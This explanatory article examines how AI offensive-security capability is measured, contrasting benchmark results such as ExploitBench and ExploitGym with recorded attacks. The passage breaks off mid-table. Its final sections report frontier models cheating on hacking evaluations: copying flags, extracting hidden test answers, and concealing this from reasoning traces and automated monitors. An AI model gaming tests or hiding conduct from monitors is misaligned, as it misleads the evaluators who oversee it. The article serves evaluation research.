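# How AI security capability is evidenced: benchmark results versus documented real-world incidents

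## What does it take to show that an AI system can attack or defend a computer network?

AI security capability is an AI system's ability to attack or protect computer systems. This includes finding software flaws, breaking into networks, spotting intruders and writing repairs. People judge this ability mainly from two kinds of evidence, benchmarks and incidents. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI systems. Incidents are recorded events outside testing in which an AI system attacked, helped to attack or was itself attacked. Other evidence falls between the two, such as results from simulated company networks and flaws that AI has found in everyday software. An AI system's own resistance to attack is a separate property, and a system with strong security capability can still be easy to attack.

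The question has become more urgent as AI systems have improved. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models completed just over a tenth of the apprentice-level tasks (work for somebody with less than a year's experience) in AISI's tests in early 2024, and half by late 2025. Developers then began to restrict access to some models. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Mythos Preview to a group of large companies and about 40 other organisations for defensive work, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no plan for a general release. In June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the US government had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, rated "Critical" under OpenAI's own safety rules,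 only to a small group of vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Developers lose customers through such restrictions, and some defenders lose a useful tool, so it matters how well the evidence supports these decisions.

### An attack, and the words for it

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides most attacks into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. Suppose a criminal targets an accountancy firm with twenty staff. In the survey stage, the criminal reads the firm's website and learns that the bookkeeper handles the invoices. In the delivery stage, the criminal emails the bookkeeper an attachment that looks like a bill. The breach happens when the bookkeeper opens it and a flaw in the office software, which the firm never patched, gives the criminal control of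 the computer. In the affect stage, the criminal reaches the server with the client files, encrypts them and demands money for the key. The firm notices no harm until this stage, but the attack would have been stopped earlier if the bookkeeper had been wary, the firm had updated its software, or someone had read an alert.

The flaw in the office software is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working way to abuse it, usually a piece of code. A flaw is called a zero-day if someone finds or uses it before the software's maker knows about it, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. The NCSC observed that attackers of every skill level tend to start with tools that anyone can download, aimed at flaws that are already public, although zero-days get most of the attention.

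A public flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies its entry in the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. An authorised body, often the software's maker, assigns the number and publishes a description with at least one reference. The entry establishes that the flaw exists, but not whether anyone has used it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much more selective list of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEVs. It set up the list through *BOD 22-01*, a directive that requires civilian federal agencies to repair the listed flaws by fixed dates. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw: a CVE number, reliable evidence of use in a real attack, and a clear remedy such as an update. CISA calls a flaw "exploitable" if an attacker could use it and "exploited" if one has tried.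 A failed attack counts as exploitation, even if the target was a decoy computer set up by defenders, but demonstration code does not. The security firm VulnCheck keeps its own KEV list.

A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. An agent is a model inside software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue through many steps towards a goal. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of text, and testers cap how many an agent may use in one attempt. This cap is called the token budget. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the budget was 2.5 million tokens for each short task and up to 100 million for a simulated network. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access rules that limit what a released model will do for a user. A sentence about what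 "the model" can do may therefore refer to an agent with a huge budget and no safeguards, or to the product customers use, and the two can differ a great deal.

### Four claims that people run together

Somebody who says that AI can hack, or that AI can protect a network, may mean any of these:

1. The system can do the task under ideal conditions. An agent finds the flaw in the office software when a tester hands it the program and plenty of time.
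2. The system can do the task against a defended target. The agent reaches the client files of a firm that installs its updates and watches its network.
3. People are using the system to do it. Criminals send such agents after accountancy firms, or the firms' own security contractors run them.
4. The use has changed the amount of harm or protection. More firms lose their files than would have lost them without AI, or fewer do.

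Completing a benchmark task is regularly treated as direct evidence of danger. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) criticizes several benchmark papers for this. It argues that a benchmark identifies a hazard and partly shows how often it might occur, but doesn't measure how widely attackers will adopt the ability or how much damage they could do with it.

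Five links lie between a capable model and actual damage: access, safeguards, intent, defences and detection.

Access is whether an attacker can use the model at all. Some of the strongest models now require users to be vetted. Anthropic (2026), for example, opened a programme in October that gives qualifying security professionals three tiers of access to its advanced cyber capabilities. But anyone can download and run some other models, and in July 2026 AISI found that the best of these did as well on its short cyber tasks as closed models released four to five months earlier. On those figures, vetting delays attackers by a few months.

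By December 2025, AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every AI system it had tested, sometimes quickly and sometimes only after many hours of expert work. Safeguards also hinder defenders, because a request to find a weakness in a program reads much the same whether the person wants to repair the program or break into it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats this difficulty as a central problem for policymakers.

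Intent is the link that technical people most easily forget. Somebody has to want to use the AI and prefer it to the methods that already work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four things that would tempt an attacker: lower cost, more victims at once, less need for skill, and a better chance of evading existing defences. Their test case is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Language models write fluent emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An industry group's count fell sharply that spring, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that had given out free web addresses. If losing free addresses hurts phishers that much, writing the emails was probably never what limited them.

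That was the position in early 2025. A year later, Bengio and colleagues judged it very likely that AI had contributed to a rise in phishing and deepfakes. The two findings need not conflict, because Lukošiūtė and Swanda had acknowledged that adoption might simply be slow. The later evidence suggests that AI's ability did lead to use, but with a delay.

Laboratory results are hardest to apply to real networks when those networks are defended. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls success at hacking puzzles "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of real-world help to attackers, since the puzzles run in isolation and real targets have people defending them. Such success is plainly not sufficient, but whether it is necessary is less certain, because Beam's developers expect better supporting software to raise its scores, so a poor score may reflect a poor set-up. AISI's simulated networks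 are somewhat closer to real ones, but in the spring of 2026 they were small, had no defenders and started the agent off already inside. AISI therefore left open how the ability would carry over to defended, real-world systems, and was building active defences into its tests.

Detection is the last chance to stop the damage, and in the firm's case it would have to come after the breach and before the files were scrambled. Detection also affects what evidence exists, because an attack that nobody detects does its harm without entering any record.

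### How much a better tool changes the harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put numbers on the whole chain. They split the risk from one type of attack into four factors, which in the simplest form multiply:

$$H = N \times A \times P \times D$$

Here H is the expected harm in a year, N the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and D the damage when it does. The full version uses ranges of values and simulation instead of single numbers. AI could increase any of the four factors by bringing in new attackers, letting each attacker try more often, making attempts more likely to succeed, or giving attackers access to richer victims.

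P depends on every stage of the attack succeeding. Suppose, with invented figures, that survey, delivery and the final stage each succeed nine times in ten, and the breach only twice in ten. About 15 attempts in 100 then succeed (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9). An AI that made the survey perfect would raise that to about 16, while one that doubled the breach's success rate would raise it to about 29. So a high score on one skill may mean almost nothing for harm or a great deal, depending on whether that skill was the bottleneck.

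To estimate the factors, Murray and colleagues showed nine security experts what a model could do on existing benchmarks and asked how each factor would change. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. This is partly because probabilities, unlike head counts, cannot go above one. Still, a benchmark of hacking tasks bears most directly on the chance of success, and the experts disagreed most about the factors that such a score least helps to estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

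Defending a network takes at least as many steps as attacking one. When an AI finds the flaw in the office software, somebody must confirm the finding, the maker must write a repair, and the accountancy firm must install it. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper on giving defenders better access to AI, describes adoption by defenders as often slower than attackers' timelines, even in organisations with money and strong motives, and gives distrust of unreliable systems as one reason. A hospital or bank wants assurance before it runs an agent on its network, which a criminal doesn't need. Defenders also face a gap between ideal conditions and real networks. *ARENA* (2026) points out that developers validate a defensive agent in one environment and customers deploy it in another, with the unstated assumption that its skill will transfer. An agent that has learned to read one format of network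 log can miss the identical attack in another.

### From puzzle to recorded attack

The forms of evidence fall roughly on a line, from those in which a tester controls nearly everything to those in which nobody does.

| Form of evidence | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | An agent solves a self-contained task, such as a capture-the-flag challenge, where success means recovering a hidden string | Defenders, neighbouring machines, consequences |
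| Known flaw | An agent reproduces, exploits or repairs a flaw in real software that people have already found | The search for a flaw that nobody knows about |
| Simulated network | An agent carries an attack or a defence through many linked steps on a cyber range, a practice network | Real users and, often, anyone fighting back |
| Live system | An agent tests software or a network in actual use, with the owner's permission | Hostile intent, and freedom to ignore the owner's rules |
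| Field use | Security staff use AI in their ordinary work, for instance to search their own code for flaws | A parallel run without the AI |
| Recorded attack | Investigators find signs that an attacker used AI | Attacks that nobody noticed, and often the AI's exact share in the work |

Puzzle-style tests let testers compare models under controlled conditions. Every model gets the same tasks and the same token budget, and testers can repeat the whole exercise. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model. If one model does better than another, the most likely reason is a difference between the models. Testers also know how many attempts failed.

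Nobody can rerun a real attack without the AI to see whether it would have worked anyway, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. Bengio and colleagues note that a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI, better detection or something unrelated, and in February 2026 they left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Recorded attacks are still more realistic than any test, because someone with access and a motive got at least some way against a target that was not built for testing. However, they are usually evidence of what a person and an AI did together, and much weaker evidence of what the AI would have managed alone.

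A lack of recorded incidents is harder to interpret than a failed test. If an agent fails the same puzzle ten times with a generous budget, that is at least some reason to think it cannot solve the puzzle. But if no one has recorded a certain kind of AI attack, models may be incapable of it, or criminals may be doing well enough without AI.

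## How is a benchmark score produced?

A benchmark score summarizes many attempts at many tasks, under conditions the testers chose. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) was designed to measure how far a model gets when it tries to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. It is a convenient example because its code and test environments are public and its procedure is typical, though newer models have surpassed its first results, from spring 2026.

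### From task to number

The testers begin by choosing tasks. Lee and Brumley took 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. Researchers had reported all of them in 2024 or later, and Google had already repaired them. V8 is well defended, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a flaw like these. The score therefore covers difficult work on one program. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*, Brumley warned that the same models might do better or worse on a web application.

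Each flaw then needs an environment, in this case a container, which is a sealed package of software that behaves the same way on any machine. The container holds the flawed version of V8, the repaired version, the source code, ordinary programming tools, a short description of the flaw and the text of the repair. The agent only has to exploit the flaw, not find it. Lee and Brumley froze every component at a fixed date because a flaw can behave differently when the software around it changes.

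The agent gets six tools, which let it fetch its instructions, run commands, list, read and write files, and submit work for grading. Its budget is 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. Testers disagree about what to cap. AISI caps tokens, while *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets a two-hour time limit. Lee and Brumley object that a time limit disadvantages a model whose maker has slow servers that day, and that a spending limit disadvantages one whose maker charges more. They note that some models took about eight times as many turns as others under ExploitGym's time limit.

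Each model made three attempts at each flaw, for a total of 123. Mythos Preview's attempts cost $204 each on average, or about $25,000 for all 123. The cheapest model cost 77 cents an attempt. Prices as high as Mythos Preview's are probably one reason testers settle for three attempts per flaw.

A grading program runs the agent's submission on a clean copy of V8 and checks for up to 16 achievements, called flags, in five tiers. The tiers are reaching the flawed code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control inside V8's protective barrier, gaining control beyond the barrier, and running code of the agent's choosing. The program repeats its checks three times with fresh random values and gives credit only if all three succeed, so a lucky guess or memorised value doesn't count. The agent may submit as often as it likes and keeps any flag it has earned.

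There is more than one way to turn the 123 lists of flags into a score. If an agent earns 4, 7 and 16 flags in its three attempts at one flaw, its average is 9 and its best is 16, the maximum. Lee and Brumley's headline figure uses the best of the three attempts, because they wanted to know whether a model can succeed at all. By that measure, Mythos Preview ran its own code by exploiting 18 of the 41 flaws, typically succeeding in two of its three attempts. None of the eight publicly available models did so with any flaw in the same basic set-up.

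Press coverage usually quoted the average number of flags. Infosecurity Magazine gave 9.90 out of 16 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5, in runs where the agents got "nudges". In Lee and Brumley's design, the software sends these automatically, for instance when an agent has gone fifty turns without submitting anything, though the magazine described them as human hints. Without nudges the averages were 9.55 and 4.30, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. Nudging does not help every model. With nudges, GPT-5.5 went from gaining limited control on 13 flaws to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. The magazine reported that Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 flaws, but Lee and Brumley's paper gives 16 for the nudged runs.

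The company that makes a model may also run the benchmark on it. Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, then sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them.

### The score as the end of a chain

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write this whole process as one formula. For a model *m* and a benchmark *b*, the score is

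$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

The formula reads from the inside outwards, and each stage works on what the stage before it produced.

- $D_b$ is the dataset: the tasks, with the correct answers or the conditions for success. It settles which skills can affect the score.
- $P_b$ is the prompt, meaning everything the testers tell the model about the task, including instructions, worked examples and the format for the answer.
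- $I_b$ is inference, the step in which the model runs. It covers the token limit, the amount of randomness in the model's choices and the signal at which it stops writing.
- $E_b$ is extraction and scoring. Something has to find the answer in the model's output and mark it, and has to decide what to do if there isn't one. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 right, its score is 72% or 90%, depending on whether a blank counts as wrong.
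- $A_b$ is aggregation, the rule that combines all the marks into one number.

Berriche and colleagues devised the formula for question sets, where the model only writes text, but it extends easily to agents. The container is then part of the dataset, and the tools, turn limit, nudges and switched-off safeguards are part of inference. The model appears in the formula only once, so a change at any other stage can change the same model's score. In the worst case Berriche and colleagues found, the score changed by more than 80 percentage points.

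The way attempts are combined can by itself change a score considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, includes a test of working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% when any of four attempts counted. If all the tasks had been equally hard and each failure a matter of luck, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%. Its failures must have clustered on the same tasks, where extra attempts helped little. A single percentage doesn't show whether a model is unreliable on every task or reliable on some and stuck on the rest.

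### Four families of benchmark

The main benchmarks differ most in what they accept as success.

| Family | Benchmark | Size | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Eight sets, from MMLU-CS to RedSage-Bench | 100 to 30,000 questions each | The answer matches the key |
| Capture-the-flag suites | Cybench | 40 tasks | The agent recovers a hidden string |
| | NYU CTF | 200 tasks | The same |
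| Known real flaws | CyberGym | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects | The agent makes the program crash because of the flaw |
| | CVE-Bench | 40 flaws in web applications | The agent exploits the flaw |
| | BountyBench | 40 cases for which companies offered rewards | Separate passes for detecting, exploiting and repairing |
| Exploit building | ExploitGym | 898 problems | The agent gains control it should not have, through the intended flaw |
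| | ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8 | Up to 16 flags for each flaw |

Knowledge questions take the fewest resources to run, but the reported size of a question set can be misleading. SecBench reports 47,910 questions, but only 3,000 were released, and Berriche and colleagues could use just the 661 in English. Four of the eight sets consist almost entirely of recall questions. Berriche and colleagues also found that a single factor accounted for 95% of the variation in scores across ten models and 23 tasks, so a model that did well on one task tended to do well on all of them. A score on knowledge questions mostly reflects the model's general ability and knowledge, and the model never has to operate a computer to get it.

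AISI's narrow suite is a capture-the-flag suite made up of short tasks. AISI groups the tasks by difficulty and reports the average success rate at each level, so that an overall average doesn't hide an improvement on expert tasks. Cybench, a public suite of the same type, no longer separates the best models. Mythos Preview scored 100% on it in single attempts, according to Rathod's (2026) blog post on Anthropic's April system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. The security firm Irregular also found scores clustered near the top on its own single-skill tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were both strong on many of these tasks but averaged 59% and 27%, respectively, on longer scenarios.

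Tests on known flaws use software that people run. CyberGym is the biggest of those in the table, and its scores are high. In June 2026 Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. But crashing a program falls far short of exploiting it. In ExploitBench's basic set-up, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws but could not use any of them to run its own code. CVE-Bench requires more than a crash, and the best agents exploited up to 13% of its tasks at its release. BountyBench is unusual because it scores repair as well as attack, on flaws that companies thought worth paying for.

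Anthropic has a larger, private test called CVE Rediscovery, in which a model must find flaws that others have already published. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the benchmark covers 1,829 flaws, of which Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% in November and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 therefore missed about 190 flaws and Opus 5.5 about 342.

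Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are different skills, and models that are close on one can differ widely on the other. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in July 2026 and judged it better than its predecessors at finding flaws but still well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly reports that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks, which hid a large gap in their ability to build exploits. The gap showed only on benchmarks hard enough to leave room for higher scores, such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

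ExploitGym, the broader of the two, has 898 problems, of which 520 come from everyday software, 185 from V8 and 193 from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent gets a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to use them to take control of the target. Wang and colleagues put a fresh hidden string where only an intruder could read it. An agent could retrieve the string by some easier route, so a second AI also reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the agent used the flaw it was given.

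Lee and Brumley distrust using a model as judge because it brings its own errors and biases. Their program-based check avoids this, but it works only for V8 and rejects some working exploits. They concede that ExploitGym's hidden string is better for counting how many flaws give an intruder any control, and recommend their own check for measuring how close an agent comes to a real attack on a browser.

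In the spring, Mythos Preview solved 157 of ExploitGym's problems (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%), with a limit of two hours per problem and the standard defences switched off. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux problems, however, solving 22 to Mythos Preview's 12. Switching the defences on cut the success rates substantially, though not to zero.

Scores have risen since, but part of the rise comes from different test conditions. By June Neowin had reported 25.95% for GPT-5.5, about double the same model's score in Wang and colleagues' paper. A longer time limit may explain much of the difference, since OpenAI's later notes refer to a six-hour limit. In September OpenAI removed the limit for its own models and reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 30.4%, but that score belongs to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable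 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Cyber scores normally come from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

The top ExploitBench score reached the maximum within months. In September, OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Anthropic's Opus 5. These are percentages, while the spring averages were flags out of 16, so the two series may not be on the same scale, but the perfect score shows that performance clearly improved. Because old flaws may have appeared in the models' training data, OpenAI also built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. OpenAI says that Sol's result partly reflects the 300-turn limit, and that the model reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. A score of 100% on the new set may be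 impossible, since some of its flaws may not allow full control.

### Time horizons

All these percentages depend on the difficulty of the tasks, so a score of 40% on one benchmark cannot be compared with 40% on another. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs, a unit that isn't tied to any one benchmark. In AISI's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Under the token cap that AISI sets for short tasks, it would succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the ones in AISI's narrow suite. The model itself may take more or less time than the expert.

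To calculate a horizon, testers first need a length for every task. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. The model then attempts every task, which gives a success rate at each length. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, and the standard method, which the research non-profit METR developed for software tasks, fits a logistic curve to this decline. The curve is S-shaped and falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones.

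The curve is a straight line if one plots the right quantities. Let *p* be the chance of success. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that figure, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. On the other axis goes the length of the task, *L*, counted in doublings. The method assumes that each doubling lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount, *k*:

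$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,(\log_2 L_{50} - \log_2 L)$$

Here $L_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the length at which both sides equal zero. Any other horizon follows from the slope. For 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives

$$L_{80} = L_{50} \times 2^{-1.39/k}$$

A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes. Its log-odds of success must rise by 1.39 to reach 80%, and each halving of task length adds 0.6, so the task must be halved about 2.3 times, making it about five times shorter. On the same curve, the model has a 77% chance of success on a one-hour task, 65% at two hours and 35% at eight hours.

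A steeper curve would bring the two horizons closer together. With a slope of 1.2 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 48 minutes. Two published horizons are directly comparable only if they use the same percentage, because one model on one set of tasks can have a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes.

AISI fits an exponential curve to the most capable models' horizons over time and expresses the trend as a doubling time. A doubling time of *T* months means growth by a factor of $2^{12/T}$ a year. In November 2025 AISI estimated 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. A 16-minute horizon would reach 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and an hour and a half at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by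 a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend on any one model, since AISI still got between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model it left out. METR's results for software tasks gave a similar 4.2 months. Lyptus Research applied METR's method to 291 offensive security tasks with help from ten professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, and every 9.8 months when measured from 2019.

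All these studies find fast growth. The horizons themselves are much less certain because they depend heavily on the token budget. Lyptus measured a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. On Lyptus's own trend, that difference equals about ten months of progress. AISI keeps its cap at 2.5 million so that old and new models face the same conditions, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

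Only six tasks in AISI's suite take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and AISI had just a few human timings for those six. Even under the token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the cap. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures to locate the point where success starts to drop, and here there were almost none. The estimates for these two models therefore have very wide upper margins, and without the cap AISI could not calculate a horizon. The suite can show only that models at this level have long horizons.

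Writing harder puzzles would help for a while, but experts must spend a day or more on each one before it can anchor the scale. AISI was also building longer tests of a different kind. In December 2026 it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a simulated company network that its designers built without a deliberate way in.

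## Why can a score be too high or too low?

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a benchmark score depends on how the test works as well as on what the model can do, so it can be too high or too low. Scores run too high because a task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train for, and because test questions leak into training data. They run too low when an agent fails for a reason irrelevant to the skill being tested, such as a limit on how often it may contact a website. Cost also lowers scores, because testers can't afford to let an agent try as hard on each of hundreds of tasks as it could on one.

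Kapoor and colleagues make this argument about all kinds of AI benchmarks. In cyber security, researchers measured several of the errors in 2026, and some were larger than others. Leaked answers, the best-known problem, seem to matter less for current models than badly built tasks and small token budgets.

### Faults in the marking

In a September 2026 audit, Berriche and colleagues used their formula for a score as a checklist. They checked every stage of eight cyber security question sets, 48,662 questions in all, for choices that change a score without any change in the model. They tested ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general models that anyone can download and four models trained specifically for cyber security. Where they could, they changed one setting and held the rest fixed, either marking stored answers again or having the model answer afresh.

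They found 15 kinds of fault, many of them mundane, and every benchmark had at least two. RedSage-Bench, the largest set, cuts off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software cut it off early and recorded blanks. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. SecEval allowed five tokens for an answer, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. Every request failed, but the marking program read letters in the error messages as answers, and a few were correct, so the model scored 0.3%. With a 16-token limit, it scored 81.4%.

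Other faults raise scores. One task in CTI-Bench, which asks for the root cause of a flaw, counts only the answers that its marking program can read. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions, it scored 0.2%. AthenaBench has a similar fault in a task on rating the severity of flaws, which affected nine of the ten models. When Berriche and colleagues counted unreadable answers as completely wrong, those nine models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 points. Some of the official answers are also wrong. An automated check of 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key found 238 errors in the key. The check covered only these disputed questions, so the error rate across whole benchmarks must be lower.

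The most extreme errors are the easiest to notice, since nobody would believe that GPT-5.4 knows almost nothing about security. Errors that reorder the models are harder to spot. When Berriche and colleagues ran everything with one common set of settings, nine of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4, moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 questions, all four specialised models dropped by between three and seven places, while Gemma-4 rose six. The shifts kept their direction in at least 97.7% of random resamplings of the questions, so luck in the choice of questions doesn't explain them. The common settings involve judgement, for instance on whether to give partial credit, so another reasonable set would produce a somewhat different order.

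The audit covers only written answers. A capture-the-flag task leaves less room for marking errors because the agent's string either matches the flag or doesn't, but a match doesn't show how the agent got the string.

### Flags without an attack

Players in hacking competitions publish their solutions afterwards, and these may be in the web text a model is trained on. Researchers call this contamination. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), describes an extreme form in which the model never interacts with the target. It invents an entire session, including the computer's replies, and finishes with a flag memorized from training.

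*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tries to measure contamination by comparing old puzzles with new ones. The researchers ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 180 puzzles from the NYU CTF suite, then on five competitions that were still in progress, when nobody had published solutions. The agents solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the new ones. The competitions' official difficulty ratings were broadly similar, but the ratings are coarse, and Lee and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effect of leaked answers from that of harder puzzles. When they told two of the models to use no prior knowledge of the particular puzzle, the number of solved puzzles fell from 49 of 360 to 35. That suggests some reliance on memory, although the instruction may also have made the models more cautious in general.

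*AICrypto* (2025), a cryptography benchmark, offers some evidence that memorized solutions don't greatly inflate scores. Of its 150 hacking puzzles, 85 had official solutions online, and models tended to do worse on those than on the other 65. If those 85 were harder, that could hide a benefit from memorization, but a large benefit would probably still show.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined individual solutions rather than comparing different puzzles. They collected 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at 240 puzzles from four suites. Two AI judges read the transcript of each attempt, which records every command and reply, and decided whether the agent had carried out an attack before the flag appeared. Security researchers who checked 92 of the attempts without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5%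 of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that none had.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags, 72.9% of them by executing an attack. They worked out another 10.9% by reasoning alone, and human reviewers accepted the reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither an executed attack nor accepted reasoning to support them. Counting only executed attacks lowered each model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 points, about 21 on average. Counting the reasoned solutions as well is arguably fairer, since a person who solves a code-breaking puzzle on paper has still solved it, and would reduce the average drop to about 12 points.

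Of the unsupported flags, 151 were in places the agent could read, and only 17 came from recall or from looking up the answer. The share of flags that lacked support depended much more on the benchmark suite than on the model. It was 8.6% on CTFTiny and 31.0% on Cybench. Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench should therefore be discounted somewhat, though that model wasn't among the six tested.

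### When the agent breaks the rules

Lee and colleagues also gave an agent a web search tool, which human players routinely use. Its success rate on the NYU puzzles rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or about 62 more successes out of 540 pairings of model and puzzle. In the logs they found 63 cases in which the agent had copied a flag from the web and eight in which it had followed a published solution, enough to account for the whole gain.

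Whether this is cheating depends on the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as an action outside the scope of the task, or one that the rules forbid, that the model takes as a shortcut to the goal. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. AISI tested five models on hacking tasks without prompting any of them to cheat, and all five tried. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 tried in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

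AISI found these attempts with an automated monitor, a language model that reads each run and labels any action that breaks the rules. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it misses. It does miss some, so the true rates are probably higher. Asking the models is no substitute, because they didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of it in 40% of cases.

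These are rates of attempted cheating, and they don't mean that the published scores are inflated. AISI states that its staff read transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheat has gone into those results. Subtracting 14% from GPT-5.4's published scores would therefore correct for cheating that, by AISI's account, has already been excluded. This depends on reviewers noticing cheats, which AISI expects to become harder as models improve.

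The effect of cheating can't always be removed from a score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, not hacking tasks, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the model had extracted information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

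| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
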